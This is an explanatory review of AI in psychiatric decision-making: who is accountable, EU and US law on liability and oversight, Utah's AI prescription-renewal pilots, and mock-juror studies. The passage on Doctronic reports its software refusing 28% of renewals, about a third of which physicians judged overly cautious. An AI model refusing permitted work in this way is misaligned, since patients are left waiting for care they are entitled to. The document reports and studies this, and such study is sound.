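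A clinician can lose the freedom to disagree with an algorithm even when no rule forbids it. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which an official body endorses a system, the hospital buys it, the clinician's insurer expects its use and the patient asks for it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a hospital may penalise clinicians for overriding software if this takes extra staff time or tests. Junior staff may feel the pressure most. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of Italian psychiatrists in which those who were younger and less experienced were more likely to practise defensively. A junior doctor on a night shift may therefore feel unsafe overriding a low risk score, even with the right to do so.

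Lawton and colleagues suggest software that shows the likely results of each treatment without recommending one, so that the clinician and patient can discuss them. They expect clinicians to be more willing to accept liability for decisions they have made themselves. But Smith and colleagues point out that an opaque probability can steer a decision in much the same way as an opaque recommendation.

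### Justified integration

Madeira and colleagues propose a standard they call "justified integration", under which clinicians do not routinely accept or reject AI output. They want a "human-in-reasoning" who thinks about what the output means for this patient, whereas the "human in the loop" that many policies require may do no more than click to approve. The clinician should know what the system is for, consider whether the patient resembles the people it was developed on, and compare its output with the history, the interview and what relatives say. If the use of AI matters to the patient's consent or trust, someone should tell the patient about it.

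In high-stakes decisions, such as discharge or compulsory care, the clinician would also record the reasons for following or overriding the output. The rule needs to cover both because, if a hospital asked for reasons only when clinicians overrode the software, following it would always be quicker and would feel safer.

Clinicians cannot meet this standard alone, so Madeira and colleagues divide accountability according to who controls each source of risk and could have prevented the harm. The developer is accountable for the product's design, its validation and the claims made about it. The provider organisation is accountable for choosing the system, testing it locally, training staff and making sure someone responds to alerts. The clinician is accountable for interpreting the output in light of what the patient says and needs.

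In a hypothetical case, a 19-year-old who has just moved to a new city comes to a crisis service at night with low mood. A model rates the patient's suicide risk as low, partly because the record is almost empty. The patient mentions having saved up tablets. The psychiatrist relies on the low score, sends the patient home and arranges no follow-up. Four days later, the patient dies by suicide.

| What went wrong | Who answers for it | What they could have done |
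|---|---|---|
| The developer knew that the model missed more cases when records were short, but told nobody | Developer | Warned buyers, or blocked the score when there was too little information |
| The hospital had never tested the model on its own patients or trained the night staff | Provider organisation | Tested it first, and taught staff when to disregard it |
| The psychiatrist heard about the tablets but let the score outweigh them | Clinician | Asked about a plan, made the tablets safe and arranged follow-up |

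Small changes to the case would shift the responsibility. If the developer had supplied a warning and the hospital had removed it from the screen, the hospital would be responsible for its absence. If the patient had not mentioned the tablets and had denied having a plan when asked, the psychiatrist would have had little reason to doubt the score, and most of the blame would belong to the developer and the hospital.

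Sometimes nobody has done anything wrong. If a model correctly estimates a 1% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, about ten of them will die. An investigator who starts from a death can easily mistake one of those ten deaths for the result of an error. The family is still owed an explanation, as the child's family is in the lorry driver's case.

Dividing accountability also makes it easier for each party to blame the others. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not absolute and expect that several parties will often be at fault. A record of the score, the warnings on the screen and the psychiatrist's reasons would help establish who knew what. The family should not have to work out whom to ask. The hospital could give the first explanation, since it chose the model and employs the psychiatrist.

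A psychiatrist who makes 20 high-stakes decisions a week with AI, and spends three minutes recording the reasons for each, loses an hour that could have gone to patients. Some clinicians will paste in a standard sentence instead, which creates evidence of reasoning that never took place. In the Vanderbilt trial, the notes contained no assessment after many decisions to assess a patient, so expecting full reasons every time would be optimistic. Madeira and colleagues suggest short templates, checks on a sample of records and protected time for review. Low-risk administrative tools would need less scrutiny, and small services could share the work of choosing and testing software.

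Madeira and colleagues say their standard still needs testing in practice. Writing down reasons might make clinicians think harder, but it might also make them more defensive, because a lawyer could later use against them their reasons for overriding the software. A trial could randomly assign clinics to record reasons or carry on as usual. Researchers could then compare how often clinicians followed good and bad recommendations, how many patients they detained and how much time the records took.

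### If software is safer without the clinician

Human control could itself harm patients. Suppose a system working alone makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Clinicians override 60 of those decisions, correcting 20 mistakes but replacing 40 right decisions with wrong ones. The total rises to 60 mistakes, 20 more than the system would have made alone.

The Three Mile Island accident also supports this worry. Elish quotes the journalist Mike Gray, who said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. The operators did not deserve all the blame they received, but the plant might have been safer if they had been unable to intervene.

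Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that clinicians have a duty to consult a tool that is more accurate than they are, but not to defer to it, because the right treatment also depends on the patient's values and circumstances. This is a good reason to override a recommendation that ignores what the patient wants, but it does not justify overrides that leave patients worse off by their own standards.

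A person can also be responsible for a system without approving each of its decisions. A hospital could let software make a certain kind of decision and appoint a director to monitor the results, stop the system if necessary and answer for the choice to use it. Utah's prescribing pilot moves in this direction by phasing out physicians' advance review of renewals. Patients could no longer argue with the person making the decision, so they would need a quick way to reach a human who could change it.

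To show that software is safer alone, researchers would have to compare it with clinicians who can override it, as well as with clinicians who have no software. In general medicine, the few studies that compared a rule alone with doctors who could override it had mixed results.

Reviewing past overrides would not settle whether they help in mental health care, because when a psychiatrist admits someone whom the software would have sent home, nobody learns what would have happened at home. Researchers could instead take disputed cases in which both options were acceptable and choose at random whether to follow the software or the clinician. They would also have to consider how serious each mistake was. If the 20 mistakes that clinicians corrected in the earlier example were missed suicide risks, and the 40 they introduced were unnecessary phone calls, the overrides would be well worth keeping.

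A trial like this is realistic for renewing a stable prescription or choosing between self-help and longer therapy, because the outcomes are common and staff can usually correct a mistake. It is much harder for suicide, because deaths are so rare that the trial would have to be enormous, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers decide at random whether to detain someone. Researchers could count suicide attempts, which are more common, but preventing attempts may not prevent deaths. They would also have to count needless detentions and patients who stopped seeking help, because a system could reduce attempts simply by keeping more people on locked wards.

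## What does the law say about who decides and who is liable?

Lawmakers deal separately with whether a company may sell clinical software, who may make decisions with it, and who pays when a patient is harmed. A company can lawfully sell a suicide risk model that a hospital then uses negligently. Madeira and colleagues point out that a psychiatrist can override a lawful model whose output doesn't fit the patient and still meet the legal standard of care.

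### Selling and supervising software in Europe

In the European Union, software that predicts relapse, supports diagnosis or recommends treatment is generally a medical device, and its maker must produce clinical evidence and monitor the software after sale. The AI Act of 2024 also requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, check that the data represent the people concerned, keep logs and tell buyers about the system's limits.

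They must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the person in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

This duty gives a psychiatrist the means to disagree with the software, but not necessarily the time. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because AI's errors can mislead even doctors trained in its use. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on makers, when the bias also depends on a system's design and on where people use it. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision, so software could act first while a person watches.

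These duties do not apply yet. Some articles published in 2026, including one by Madeira and colleagues, give August 2026 as the main starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it. There are now two starting dates, depending on why the Act classes the software as high-risk.

| Software | Why it is high-risk | Duties begin |
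|---|---|---|
| A program that sets priorities in an emergency department without assessing patients clinically | The Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| A crisis chatbot that ranks messages by urgency without assessing patients clinically | The Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| A suicide risk model or treatment recommender that is a medical device and needs outside approval | It is a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

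The first two examples come from the European Commission's *Essential Services*. For the third, *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets two conditions. EU product law must cover the software and must require an outside body to assess it before sale. Device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the August 2028 deadline applies to most clinical tools that advise psychiatrists. The original deadline for medical devices was August 2027, not August 2026, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The duties could still change, because the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

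Software already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that starts selling a suicide risk model in July 2028 could keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption spares hospitals from losing tools they depend on, but it also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

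Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. This ban could cover some mental health chatbots. Hospitals that use AI must also help their staff understand it, but the Digital Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

Patients have a limited right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers significant decisions based on the uses the Act lists, but not those based on regulated products. A patient could ask how a simple sorting program affected the decision to place them at the back of the queue, but could not use this rule to ask about a diagnostic device their psychiatrist relied on, even if the diagnosis led to detention.

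Data protection law may help some of these patients. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, such as explicit consent, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The rule may apply even if a clinician makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose night staff send home everyone with a low score might be making automated decisions, even though a doctor signs each discharge.

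### Who pays in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which older liability rules often handled badly because they were designed around physical injuries and tangible goods.

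A patient usually can't examine how a model works, so the directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect. It may also presume that an established defect caused the harm if defects of that kind typically cause such harm.

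In the earlier hypothetical, a 19-year-old died after a model gave a low risk score based on an almost empty record. The directive would help the family sue the developer for selling the model without warning that it missed such cases. Claims that the hospital should have tested the model on its own patients and trained its staff are negligence claims, which national law governs, so the directive would not help the family prove them.

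The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims of this kind. It would have given claimants access to evidence and allowed courts to presume a causal link, unless the defendant disproved it, if someone had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output and the resulting damage. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it expected no agreement. Families in Lisbon and Rome can therefore rely on similar product rules against a developer but must use different negligence rules against a hospital.

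Italy's Law 132/2025 treats AI in health care as an aid and affirms that people are responsible for clinical decisions. It also prohibits using AI to restrict access to care in a discriminatory way. Madeira and colleagues caution that this position may leave clinicians with most of the responsibility unless they can recover money from the maker of a defective system or from a negligent employer.

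Germany influences care through payment instead. Its statutory health insurance can reimburse digital health applications that show a positive effect. Madeira and colleagues suggest that approval for reimbursement may come to shape what counts as reasonable practice. If so, a psychiatrist who ignored an approved tool might have to explain why.

The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act and has no special statute on liability for AI-assisted care. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that counts as a medical device. In a negligence case, an English court asks whether a responsible body of clinicians would have acted as the defendant did, and whether their view stands up to logical analysis. Clinical guidelines are relevant evidence, and NICE advises against using risk categories to decide who gets care after self-harm. A psychiatrist who withheld care because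 of a low risk score would therefore find the decision hard to defend, however well the software had performed in tests. An NHS trust normally pays any compensation for its employees' negligence.

### What American law lets software decide

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies need permission to sell medical software. Under a 2016 federal law, some clinical decision support software is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the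 other conditions.

Opacity therefore has legal consequences. A short equation that shows how many points each fact adds to a risk score is a good candidate for the exemption, but a neural network that gives only a number is not. The case is less clear when a second program supplies an explanation afterwards, since the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

US states decide who may practise medicine or therapy. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions and mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they need written consent if it records or transcribes a session. Each violation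 can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The Illinois law leaves an important gap for psychiatry because its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. A psychologist who let software detect a client's mood from their voice would appear to break the law, while other rules would apply to a psychiatrist who did the same. The law also can't ensure that a therapist checks a plan before approving it.

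Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that bars mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly to patients but lets them use it for administrative tasks.

Utah has relied more on guidance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) allows therapists, including psychiatrists, to use AI in assessing risk, diagnosing and planning treatment. They should obtain informed consent, keep checking the output and maintain their own judgement. In the guidance's example, a model trained on many cases of postnatal depression in women aged 20 to 40 might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old who has never been pregnant. Any therapist who knew the patient would catch that error, but most errors are less obvious.

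Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, and the software may not base its output solely on data about groups. If an insurer's model predicts that most patients with similar symptoms recover within eight sessions, the insurer can't refuse a ninth on that basis alone. The law does not stop software from approving care, so a professional has to be involved only when the insurer might refuse it.

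### Pilots that let software renew psychiatric drugs

Utah's prescribing pilots also let software approve requests by itself and send the doubtful ones to a clinician. But if an insurer's software wrongly approves a therapy session, the insurer loses money, whereas a wrongly renewed prescription may harm the patient.

Both of Utah's pilots cover psychiatric drugs. Legion Health's planned pilot covers only these, while Doctronic's covers 192 drugs, including treatments for depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Neither company's software may renew controlled substances. Constantin reports that patients must opt in to Legion's pilot and can ask for a clinician at any time.

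The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the Legion pilot by citing the shortage of mental health professionals, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. For 12 months, the state will not take certain licensing actions over the use of AI to authorise renewals. It has not waived liability, so a patient who is harmed can still sue. After the two stages of physician review described earlier, a random sample will still be checked each month.

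Early results from Doctronic are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the software and physicians disagreed, Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate. But a practitioner was still authorising every request, so the results do not show how safe the software would be on its own. The state also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

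Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of two reviewing physicians found the renewal appropriate. This may be less reassuring than it sounds. Two physicians who each independently approved only 83% of renewals would produce the same result, because both would object to only about 3% (17% × 17%). Legion's required agreement rate of more than 98% would be a much weaker safeguard if the state counted agreement this way.

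Doctronic's software declined 28% of renewal requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and considered the other 31% overly cautious. That is about 19 justified refusals and nine unnecessary ones per 100 requests. The company says it can adjust the software to approve more. That would save some patients a delay, but the state would need to check that the software did not also start approving requests it was right to refuse.

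Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, warning in a letter that without contact with a physician, patients might "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (quoted in Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). This is a particular concern with antidepressants, because a patient may be stable on a drug that only partly works or that they no longer need. A renewal request gives a doctor a chance to ask about both.

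According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board also argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the platform was operating safely at that standard and noting that physicians were overseeing it. Those are fair reasons not to stop the first stage, but they aren't evidence that the software will meet the standard once physicians stop checking requests in advance.

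Other states may go further than Utah, whose temporary waiver does not give software its own authority to make decisions. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills that would do so by licensing AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, subject to audits. Someone would still have to pay for the software's mistakes, and Doctronic says it already has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

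### How liability rules could change a psychiatrist's decisions

Courts have given psychiatrists little guidance on AI. Discussing Utah's pilots in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a law professor there, said that courts had not worked out who was liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." An October 2026 review of European law by Madeira and colleagues likewise cites no ruling on a psychiatrist who followed or rejected an AI recommendation, and treats the question as one that courts may have to decide later.

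Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide such cases. Madeira and colleagues adapt three from the work of Bottomley and Thaldar.

| Model | Who bears the cost of harm | What it encourages a psychiatrist to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | A clinician who reasonably follows a validated system is partly protected | Follow the score, even when the patient's account points the other way |
| Deviance | The clinician is fully liable, because the software is only a tool | Practise defensively, or avoid the software |
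| No-fault | Insurance or a public fund pays, and the patient need not prove fault | Decide with less fear of being sued |

The no-fault model would help patients because they would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. But developers and hospitals might take less care if somebody else always paid. Madeira and colleagues would therefore combine the model with strict regulation and a power to recover money from those at fault. They prefer to divide liability among developers, hospitals and clinicians, in line with their proposal for shared accountability.

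When a patient has a low score but the psychiatrist is uneasy, the reliance model makes it legally safer to send the patient home, because the score offers some protection. Under the deviance model the score offers none, so it is safer to admit the patient.

When the score is high but the psychiatrist thinks the patient can go home, both models give the psychiatrist a legal reason to admit. Under the reliance model, a psychiatrist who discharged the patient would give up the protection that comes from following the software. Under the deviance model, the family's lawyer could point to a warning that the psychiatrist ignored. Most of these warnings are false, as the earlier calculations showed, so a psychiatrist who admitted flagged patients mainly to avoid a lawsuit would detain or admit many people for no benefit.

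Psychiatrists already practise defensively without AI. Most of the 254 Italian psychiatrists in the survey mentioned earlier reported doing so, and women were more likely to than men. Having faced a complaint was not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who did not, which suggests that fear of a claim can change behaviour without direct experience of one. Italian psychiatrists have particular reason to worry, because a doctrine called the "position of guarantee" can make them responsible for some consequences of what their patients do, as well as for their own diagnoses and treatment. The survey covered only one country and did not test how psychiatrists respond to software.

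Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of whether such fears are realistic. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a written case in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was later harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient towards physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

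In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
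| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI had found fared significantly worse legally than those without AI. When the AI had missed it too, using it gave them no clear protection. These results suggest that a psychiatrist who sends home a patient with a high risk score faces more legal risk with the software than without it, and that a low score may help little in court.

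In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49%. In the cancer case, the share fell from 79% to 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A psychiatrist could make a stronger defence based on false alarms, because false alarms about suicide are so common.

Neither experiment involved psychiatry, and participants decided after reading a short case, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury. A missed brain bleed is visible on the scan afterwards, so jurors can see that the AI was right. But the suicide of a patient with a high score does not show that the score was accurate or that a reasonable psychiatrist would have acted on it, though jurors may well assume both.
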